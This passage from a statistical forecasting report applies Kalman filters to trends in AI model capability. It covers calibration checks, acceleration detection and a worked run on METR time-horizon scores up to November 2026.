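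That extra test doesn't help in the running example. Once the filter settles, F is constant, so v²/F has the right spread whenever it has the right average. If the analyst assumes R = 1.32 and Q = 0.0066, the average is exactly 1, but the 95% interval for the trend a year ahead contains the true value only 59% of the time.

Longer-range forecasts show that this pair is wrong. The squared error in the forecast score, divided by the variance the filter expects, averages 1.0 at one month ahead, 1.3 at 12 months and 1.6 at 24. With the correct variances, it averages 1 at every range. Chen, Heckman and colleagues (2021) used the same principle on simulated data in *Time Dependence in Kalman Filter Tuning*. With a single time step, a whole curve of noise settings looked consistent, but the curves for different time steps all crossed at the true values. A series of 25 monthly scores covers only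 two separate 12-month periods, so when a series is this short, the check can reveal only large errors.

### Counting misses

Interval coverage is easier to explain to people who use the forecasts. An analyst counts the scores that fell outside their published intervals. With 24 forecasts and 95% intervals, a correct filter averages 1.2 misses and has three or fewer in 97% of series. A filter with Q ten times too small still has three or fewer in about 84% of series, because most of the fault doesn't show up in month-ahead score intervals.

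Counting at two interval widths gives more information than counting at one. If about half the scores fall inside the 50% intervals but five of 24 fall outside the 95% intervals, the noise settings are about right for typical errors, but extreme errors are more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Widening every interval would then be the wrong repair.

### Forecasts on held-out data

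All these checks can make a filter look better than it is if the analyst chose its variances using the same scores. In a fairer test, the analyst fits everything on data up to some date, forecasts what came later, then moves the date forward and repeats. Many published forecasts skip this test. Ge and colleagues, who predicted a plateau, judged their curve by its error on the data they had fitted it to, because so few AI models were available.

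*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) is an early example of the stricter method. It divided 38 AI models into four groups by release date, fitted six forecasting methods on the earliest group and tested them on the next, then added that group to the training data and repeated. Predicting a benchmark score directly from the release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting general capability from the date, and then the score from capability, reduced the error to 8.2 points. This supports tracking a single hidden level, although the errors come from few frontier AI models. The same two-step method also did badly with one other combination of inputs, giving an error of 19.7 points when it used training compute to predict a rating based on human preferences, and then the rating to predict the score.

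The best example of method is Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of growth curves. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. The eight candidates were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning AI models, a line with at most one break, and five curves that accelerate at different rates, the most extreme of which reaches infinity on a finite date.

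The first fit for each measure used enough data to give every curve at least four or five points. Epoch calculated errors for the next release and for all releases within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main horizon in advance, which prevented it from later picking whichever horizon favoured a preferred curve.

Epoch also checked whether the ranking depended on a few data points. It removed each observation in turn or, for the daily series, each block of 10% of the days, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Of the four measures, only the WeirdML index showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows an AI model only five attempts and no outside tools, which may be why recent training has helped less there. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

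Anyone who copies this design to test a filter should allow for two problems. Epoch fitted each curve only to past data, but the idea of separating reasoning models came from hindsight, and a forecaster in early 2024 would not have considered that curve. Epoch also compared average errors, which depend only on the central forecasts. A filter should be scored on its intervals too, for example with the log-likelihood of each held-out score, which penalises intervals that are too wide or too narrow. The analyst must also refit Q and R at every step, or later scores will influence earlier forecasts.

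### False alarms about acceleration

Detecting a change of pace as it happens is harder than finding one in hindsight. Ho and colleagues tested a simple detector on artificial data whose true trend they knew. They fitted two joined straight lines, with an automatically chosen break, to the estimated capabilities of frontier AI models, and raised an alarm if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor. With moderate noise, the detector found a doubling of pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

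They then generated data with no acceleration. The detector still raised an alarm in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and series length. At that average rate, if a real acceleration occurred in one period out of ten and the detector never missed one, fewer than one alarm in four would be genuine. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases that deserve a closer look. On real data, the detector found a break in April 2024 and a slope ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2.

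Being free to choose the break date probably causes much of the problem, because among many possible dates, one will usually separate a run of unlucky scores from a run of lucky ones. Dividing one noisy slope by another adds to the problem when the earlier slope is small. Anthropic ran a similar test for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, with breaks at each of the three preceding AI models. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the break. Anthropic also refitted its capability scale at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new AI model had looked like a break when it appeared.

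A test on innovations starts from the forecast of no change. The analyst freezes the drift, divides each later innovation by its expected standard deviation, adds up the n results and divides by √n:

S = (v₁/√F₁ + … + vₙ/√Fₙ) / √n

If the trend is not accelerating and the variances are correct, S is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the analyst can choose the false-alarm rate beforehand. For example, a threshold of 1.64 gives a rate of 5%.

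The drawback is slower detection. If the pace in the running example doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 doublings a month, the average innovation rises from zero to 0.25 doublings in the first month and almost 1.2 after a year. The innovations have a standard deviation of 1.12, so S passes 1.64 only 40% of the time after six months and 85% after twelve. With R = 0.1, which is close to the score-specific part of the noise in METR's 2025 data, the six-month figure rises to 74%.

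The 5% false-alarm rate holds only for one test over a period fixed in advance. An analyst who repeats the test every month has more chances of a false alarm and needs a higher threshold. Engineers often run sums over several windows at once, using short ones to catch sudden faults and long ones to catch slow drift. MITRE's patent *Systems and Methods for fault detection in Kalman filter estimation* (2025) describes a set of monitors that accumulate the same statistic over different periods, each with its own preset threshold.

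A wrong Q also makes the false-alarm rate wrong. If Q is ten times too small, ordinary wandering of the trend looks like a change of pace, and a 12-month test raises a false alarm about 20% of the time. The signs of the innovations only partly distinguish a Q that is too small from a wrong drift. A wrong drift pushes the innovations in one direction permanently, while a small Q produces runs in both directions, so a single run could come from either error.

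The baseline has to stay fixed during the test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes this point about Anthropic's safety threshold for a doubling in the rate of progress. If the baseline keeps updating, a steady acceleration raises it too, and the test may never detect the break. The slope in a local linear trend updates this way, so the filter's innovations can look normal throughout an acceleration. Forecasters can use that filter to forecast and run a second one with a fixed drift to detect acceleration.

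Later releases remain the best check. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report suggested from only six data points that the pace might have increased in 2024. AI models released afterwards confirmed the faster trend.

### Adding variance

When the average of v²/F differs from 1 but neighbouring innovations are uncorrelated, the gain is probably about right. The analyst can then multiply Q and R by the average, which corrects the width of the intervals without changing the central forecasts. If neighbouring innovations are correlated, the sign of the correlation shows which variance to change. When the average is too high, the analyst can increase R if the correlation is negative or Q if it is positive.

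With 24 innovations, the average has a standard error of 0.29 even when the filter is perfect, so changing the variances after every reading of 0.8 or 1.3 would mostly add noise to the intervals. It is better to look for a specific source of missing variance, such as differences between AI models that a published confidence interval leaves out.

### Variances that change

R should rise when AI models approach the top of a test suite, and an analyst who has measured that increase can enter it directly. Estimating the increase from the innovations is much less reliable, because an average of the latest 12 squared innovations has a standard error of 41%, and a longer window reacts too late to be useful.

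Adaptive filters estimate Q and R while they track the state. Moghe and colleagues prove that the estimates in their version converge to the true variances if the data vary enough. But the proof assumes that the true variances are constant, so it does not cover a test that becomes noisier over time. The convergence is also a long-run result, and a series of 25 AI scores may be too short for it to apply, so adaptive estimation seems a poor choice here.

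### Outliers and jumps

Sometimes one score is far from the forecast while the rest look typical. Epoch's data give some reason to expect this. Ho and colleagues ran four tests of whether the residuals from their trend were normally distributed. Three rejected normality, and one gave no evidence against it.

Deleting an outlier distorts every later check of the filter. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) calculates the size of the distortion. If the analyst drops every score outside the filter's 95% interval, the remaining values of v²/F average 0.76 even when the filter is correct. An analyst who aims for 1 will then reduce R, which narrows the intervals and causes the filter to reject more good scores. Comparing the average with 0.76 instead of 1 avoids this. Choosing whichever of several published scores lies closest to the forecast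 lowers the average in a similar way.

Another approach keeps every score but gives surprising ones less weight. It replaces the normal distribution for observation noise with Student's t, a bell curve with heavier tails. A simple version multiplies R by (ν + v²/F)/(ν + 1) before calculating the gain, where a smaller ν means heavier tails. The filter then responds more slowly to real jumps. With ν = 4, the filter in the running example would need six releases to close half the gap after a jump of four doublings, compared with four for the ordinary filter.

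An analyst can allow for the opposite explanation by running several filters in parallel, each with its own assumptions and weight. After every score, the analyst multiplies each filter's weight by the probability density that the filter had assigned to that score, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The combined estimate is the weighted average of the filters' estimates.

Suppose one filter has the usual settings and a weight of 95%. The other, with 5%, allows for a sudden jump in capability this month with a standard deviation of two doublings. The forecast is 4.8 hours, as before. The table compares the estimates after a score of 16 hours and after one of 76 hours:

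| Method | Estimate after 16 hours | Estimate after 76 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter | 6.1 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Heavy-tailed noise, ν = 4 | 5.8 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Two weighted filters | 6.3 hours | 30 hours |

The methods give nearly the same result for the moderate surprise. After the extreme one, the method with heavy-tailed noise attributes the score to noise, while the weight on the jump filter rises from 5% to 77%. Each response is correct under its own assumption, and one score isn't enough to tell which assumption is right. The next release usually is, so a forecaster who has to publish before then should probably report both estimates.

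Parallel filters also have drawbacks. The analyst has to choose how likely and how large the jumps are, and a short series may contain no jumps to estimate these from. If the analyst only multiplies the weights each month, a filter that forecasts badly for a few years ends up with almost no weight and regains it too slowly when conditions change. Giving every filter a minimum weight prevents this but makes the combined forecast slightly worse in quiet periods.

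### A break at a known date

If an identifiable event changed the pace of progress, the analyst can let the drift change once, on the date of that event. An obvious candidate is the release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The analyst adds the size of the change to the filter as another unknown state with a diffuse prior. The gain then stays low in quiet periods, whereas a single large slope variance would raise it throughout.

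A year of monthly scores measures the change only roughly. In the running example, the standard error after 12 releases is 0.09 doublings a month, even if the earlier drift is known exactly. By comparison, going from one doubling every seven months to one every four is a change of 0.11 doublings a month. Reducing R to 0.1 lowers the standard error only to 0.07, because the trend's own shocks also obscure the change.

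The date of a break must come from evidence other than the scores. Choosing the date that best fits the scores brings back the false-alarm problem, and adding a break after every surprising release would soon reduce the trend to a line through the latest few scores. Knowing about a past break doesn't help predict the next one, so forecasts more than a year or two ahead still need some slope variance.

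### Simulating the whole procedure

Each repair adds a decision that the usual formulas for forecast intervals don't account for. The analyst can measure the combined effect of these decisions by simulation. This involves choosing plausible true values for Q, R and the drift, generating several thousand artificial series as short as the real one, and repeating on each the same selection of AI models, variance estimation, tests and repairs. The share of forecast intervals that contain the simulated true value is the procedure's real coverage.

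In the running example, about 30% of series with 25 releases give an estimate of zero for Q, and the year-ahead intervals from those series contain the truth less than 40% of the time. Even if the intervals from all the other series had 95% coverage, overall coverage would be below 80%. The analyst could then widen the intervals until the simulated coverage reaches 95%, or use an informative prior on Q and run the simulation again.

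With 2,000 series, chance shifts the measured coverage by only about half a percentage point. How the series are generated matters far more. Generating them all with Q = 0.05 tests the procedure only for that value, so it is worth repeating the simulation with Q = 0.005 and Q = 0.5. Some of the series should also break the filter's assumptions, with a shared error that grows near the top of the test suite, a sudden change of pace or a trend that curves upward.

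## A complete run on METR's time horizons

METR's published time horizons provide enough data to run the filter from GPT-4 in March 2023 to a forecast for November 2026. The run is an illustration made for this report, and METR has not published or checked the resulting estimates.

### Nine record-setting AI models

| AI model | Released | Horizon in hours (95% interval) | In doublings | Published variance | R |
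|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 14 March 2023 | 0.058 (0.027 to 0.115) | −4.10 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | 6 November 2023 | 0.060 (0.027 to 0.125) | −4.06 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 0.083 (0.05 to 0.17) | −3.58 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 1.00 (0.53 to 1.77) | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 2.02 (1.23 to 3.35) | 1.01 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
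| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 3.57 (1.95 to 8.0) | 1.83 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 5.33 (2.83 to 12.2) | 2.42 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3 to 66) | 3.58 | 0.86 | 1.22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 16, see below (8.5 to 55) | 4.00 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

The first seven scores come from the January 2026 update that introduced METR's larger task suite. The published variance comes from converting the interval to doublings. R is that variance increased by 30% for uncertainty in the human times, plus 0.1 for real differences between AI models.

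METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite, so the run uses 16 hours as Mythos Preview's time horizon. Using the midpoint of the interval on a logarithmic scale instead, 21.6 hours, would raise the final forecast by 11%.

The series has other flaws. METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, applies to the last two rows but not to the first seven, so the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 probably looks smaller than it was. Including only record scores also favours models whose measured horizons were too high by chance. Adding Claude Opus 4, which came out a month after o3 and scored lower, would reduce the final estimate by less than 2%, but one model is too few to estimate the size of this bias.

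In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian recomputed the horizons of AI models in the 2-to-15-minute range, and some of the new values fell outside METR's 95% intervals. An R based on those intervals may therefore be too small for the two GPT-4s and GPT-4o in the early rows, at least if we read the scores as literal task lengths.

### Eight corrections by hand

The drift is 0.25 doublings a month and Q is 0.05 a month, as in the running example. Releases are now an uneven number of months apart, so the filter multiplies both by the gap δ:

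a = m + 0.25δ

P = V + 0.05δ

The other formulas are unchanged: v = y − a, F = P + R, K = P/F, new m = a + Kv and new V = KR.

GPT-4's first score sets the starting level at −4.10, with a variance of 0.48. For the November version, released 7.8 months later, the filter predicts a level of −4.10 + 1.95 = −2.15, with P = 0.48 + 0.39 = 0.87. The score is −4.06, so v is −1.91. F is 0.87 + 0.52 = 1.39, which gives a gain of 0.87/1.39 = 0.62. The correction lowers the estimate by 1.19 doublings, to −3.34, and the new estimate's variance is 0.62 × 0.52 = 0.32.

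The remaining rows repeat this calculation. The figures are rounded to two decimals, so recalculating from them may change the last digit slightly.

| AI model | δ | a | P | v | F | K | New m | New V | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first) | none | none | none | none | none | 1.00 | −4.10 | 0.48 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November) | 7.8 | −2.15 | 0.87 | −1.91 | 1.39 | 0.62 | −3.34 | 0.32 | 5.9 minutes |
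| GPT-4o | 6.2 | −1.79 | 0.63 | −1.79 | 0.99 | 0.64 | −2.94 | 0.23 | 7.8 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.4 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 1.05 | 0.66 | −0.20 | 0.23 | 52 minutes |
| o3 | 1.7 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.6 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.7 | 1.57 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 1.68 | 0.19 | 3.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.58 | 0.37 | −0.17 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 2.51 | 0.21 | 5.7 hours |
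| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 3.11 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 1.55 | 0.21 | 3.21 | 0.26 | 9.3 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.0 | 3.71 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.07 | 0.33 | 3.81 | 0.24 | 14.0 hours |

Opus 4.6 gets the lowest gain after the start because its interval is so wide. The filter predicted 8.6 hours, METR measured 12, and the updated estimate is 9.3. When METR (2026) left out the public tasks, the measurement fell to 7.2 hours. Using that measurement would have given an estimate of 8.3 hours, so lowering the measurement by 40% lowers the estimate by only 10%.

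In the final estimate of 14 hours, Mythos Preview has a weight of 33%, Opus 4.5 has 23%, and Opus 4.6 has only 14%, even though it is newer than Opus 4.5. The three scores from 2023 and 2024 have a combined weight of less than 3%. This is fortunate because a drift of 0.25 was plainly wrong for those years. The filter's forecasts for the last two of those scores were more than three times the actual values.

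The innovations show a second fault: R is too large for the recent scores. Over the last four scores, v²/F averages only 0.09. With the right variances, an average that small would occur only about one time in 75. The likely reason is the error that all of METR's scores share. Over the whole run, v²/F still averages 0.95, close to the expected value of 1, because the two misses from 2023 and 2024 account for more than three quarters of the total. The drift is too fast for the early scores, and in the average this offsets the overly large R.

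### The forecast for November 2026

20 November 2026 is 7.5 months after Mythos Preview's release. Over that time, the filter adds 7.5 × 0.25 = 1.88 doublings to its estimate and 7.5 × 0.05 = 0.38 to its variance. The forecast is 5.68 doublings, or 51 hours, with a variance of 0.61. In the next table, one setting changes at a time.

| Setting | Estimate for April | Forecast for November | 95% interval for the trend |
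|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 14.0 hours | 51 hours | 18 to 149 hours |
| R from published intervals alone | 14.3 hours | 52 hours | 19 to 145 hours |
| Q ten times smaller | 12.5 hours | 46 hours | 28 to 74 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 9.8 hours | 21 hours | 7 to 60 hours |
| Doubling every 3 months | 18.4 hours | 104 hours | 36 to 302 hours |

The choice of R hardly affects the forecast. Leaving out the extra noise changes it by 2%, and even dividing every R in the main run by four gives a forecast of 55 hours. A smaller Q lowers the forecast by a tenth but makes the interval much narrower, from a factor of 2.9 on either side to 1.6. Nine scores are too few to determine which interval is right.

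The drift matters most for the central forecast. Slowing the pace from one doubling every four months to one every seven cuts the forecast by a factor of 2.5. Any error in the drift is multiplied by 12.2 months, which is the 7.5 months of the forecast plus the 4.7-month weighted average age of the scores. With about three years of data, random shocks alone give an estimated drift a standard deviation of about 0.037 doublings a month. Including this uncertainty widens the main interval to roughly 15 to 175 hours.

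The scores do support the faster pace. With a seven-month doubling time, all six innovations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onward are positive, by between 0.6 and 2 doublings. The statistic S, which adds up standardised innovations, is 3.0, a value that a correct drift would reach only about once in 800 series. Those odds overstate the evidence because the starting point was chosen in hindsight, but a seven-month pace is still hard to defend for the period since early 2025. Recent growth may even have been faster than the main run assumes. On METR's new suite, the doubling time for AI models released since 2024 was 89 days, or 2.9 months.

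### Cotra's revision

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made her forecast for the end of 2026 on 14 January. She said the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because the pace might have picked up, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours.

On a logarithmic scale, those percentiles correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings. Using the scores up to Opus 4.5, the filter gives 0.93 for the same date, so the two forecasts were about equally uncertain. The filter had a small advantage because it used METR's re-estimates, which came out later that month. But its central forecast was 56 hours, more than twice hers, and nearly all of the difference comes from the drift. Going from five hours in November 2025 to her 24 hours at the end of 2026 requires one doubling every 5.8 months.

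Then METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In the main run, this raises the year-end forecast from 56 hours to 60.

The comparison is fairer if the filter starts where she did. Suppose it had estimated five hours for Opus 4.5 and used her implied drift of 0.17 doublings a month. It would have predicted 6.7 hours for early February. A score of 12 hours is 0.85 doublings above that prediction, so a gain of 0.21 raises the estimate by 0.18 doublings and the year-end forecast from 24 hours to 27.

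Cotra moved to more than 100 hours.

No gain could have raised the filter's year-end forecast to 100 hours. Even a gain of 1, which treats the score as exact, puts the level at 12 hours and the forecast at 43. To reach 100 hours from a level of 12, the horizon would have to double every 3.5 months. From the filter's lower level of 7.5 hours, it would have to double every 2.9 months, which happens to match METR's figure for AI models since 2024. Most of her revision is therefore a change in drift, which one noisy score could not justify on its own.

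Cotra wrote that she did not take the specific number literally and relied on other evidence as well. Opus 4.6 had solved most of the suite's longest software tasks at least once, and four of them reliably. Outside METR's tests, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, which would each take a person weeks or months. With ten months of the year left, she also found it implausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year.

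Cotra also argued that a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to split between several people, but a month's work usually divides into smaller pieces. If most large software projects can be divided this way, an AI agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She thought this probably wouldn't work fully, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

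A forecaster can't enter any of this into the filter as a score. The browser and the compiler are especially hard to use, because people chose to publicise them and because they came with unusually precise specifications. Cotra thought AI agents already had horizons above 100 hours on work like that, but not on the kinds of tasks in METR's suite. A forecaster could still use this evidence to set the drift, by putting more weight on the faster of two plausible paces.

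In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, however, readers noticed that Opus 4.6 stood out much less at the 80% horizon, the task length at which an AI model succeeds four times in five. Its 80% horizon lay roughly on a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2. The 50% and 80% horizons had always risen together, so a jump in only one of them suggested measurement noise. But the comparison isn't clean, because the failures on very easy tasks that raise the 50% horizon also lower the 80% one, and the gap between the two is partly a result of METR's success curve.

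### METR's update of 20 November

METR published new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

If a work week is 40 hours, the main forecast of 51 hours was 0.36 doublings too high. The forecast with a seven-month doubling time was 0.95 doublings too low, and the one with a three-month doubling time was 1.4 doublings too high. These forecasts are for an AI model released on the day of the update. For a model released three months earlier, the main run gives 31 hours, which is too low.

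Adding 40 hours to the table as a tenth score would be a mistake, because the update uses a new suite with much longer tasks. January's change of suite raised recent scores by 0.30 doublings on average.

Even without a change of suite, one score is a weak test. If its R is the same as Mythos Preview's, the forecast for the score has a variance of 0.61 + 0.71 = 1.32, or a standard deviation of 1.15 doublings. The miss of 0.36 and the seven-month forecast's miss of 0.95 are both within one standard deviation. The growth rate is probably firmer evidence than the level, because ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times affect it much less. A doubling time of 3.6 months is close to the four months assumed in the main run and about half of the seven months in the other forecast.

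Another six weeks at the reported pace would take the time horizon from 40 hours in November to about 52 by the end of the year, more than double Cotra's January median but only half of her revised forecast. The filter's year-end forecasts of 56 and 60 hours were closer to 52, mostly because of its assumed drift, which an analyst could have got wrong. With Cotra's January drift, the filter's forecast would have stayed near 27 hours until later releases raised it.

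These forecasts apply only to work with a checkable answer. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that AI models in the same update were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is unclear whether progress on coding carries over to such judgements, and a longer series of software scores won't answer that question.

### A possible change of slope

Two weeks before the update, METR reported evidence that the drift had changed. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's AI models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

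The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the growth rate since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including AI models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its AI models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models, which would explain the gap.

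The filter can represent such a change as a new drift that starts on a known date. Suppose the drift was 0.25 doublings per month until the release of Opus 4.5 and 1.9 times that afterwards, or one doubling every 2.1 months. The forecast for 20 November then rises from 51 hours to about 250. With the all-developer multiplier of 1.4, the forecast is about 100 hours.

The two scores after Opus 4.5, for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, are almost exactly as probable with a drift of 0.475 as with 0.25, so they give almost no evidence about which of these paces is right. If we enter Mythos Preview at 21.6 hours instead of 16, the two scores become 1.4 times as probable with the faster drift as with the slower one.

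METR's November level may be more informative, but that depends on when the AI model behind it came out. The 40-hour score is about 13 times as probable under the old drift as under the faster one if the model came out just before the update, but less than twice as probable if it came out three months earlier. Neither ratio accounts for the new task suite. They also ignore that GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI while the estimate of 1.9 applies to Anthropic, and progress at one company can speed up without much effect on a trend that covers them all.

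A single change of drift may also be the wrong description. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the speed-up could compound. Researchers' labour is only one input to progress, alongside computing power for training and experiments, so AI would have to make that labour perhaps ten times as productive, on her rough estimate, to double the overall pace. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own productivity gain at about twelvefold. If better AI models raise this factor further, the slope will keep rising instead of settling at a new value.

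Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong. Nine scores are far too few to estimate how fast the slope itself is rising, so a forecaster would have to base that rate almost entirely on arguments like Cotra's.
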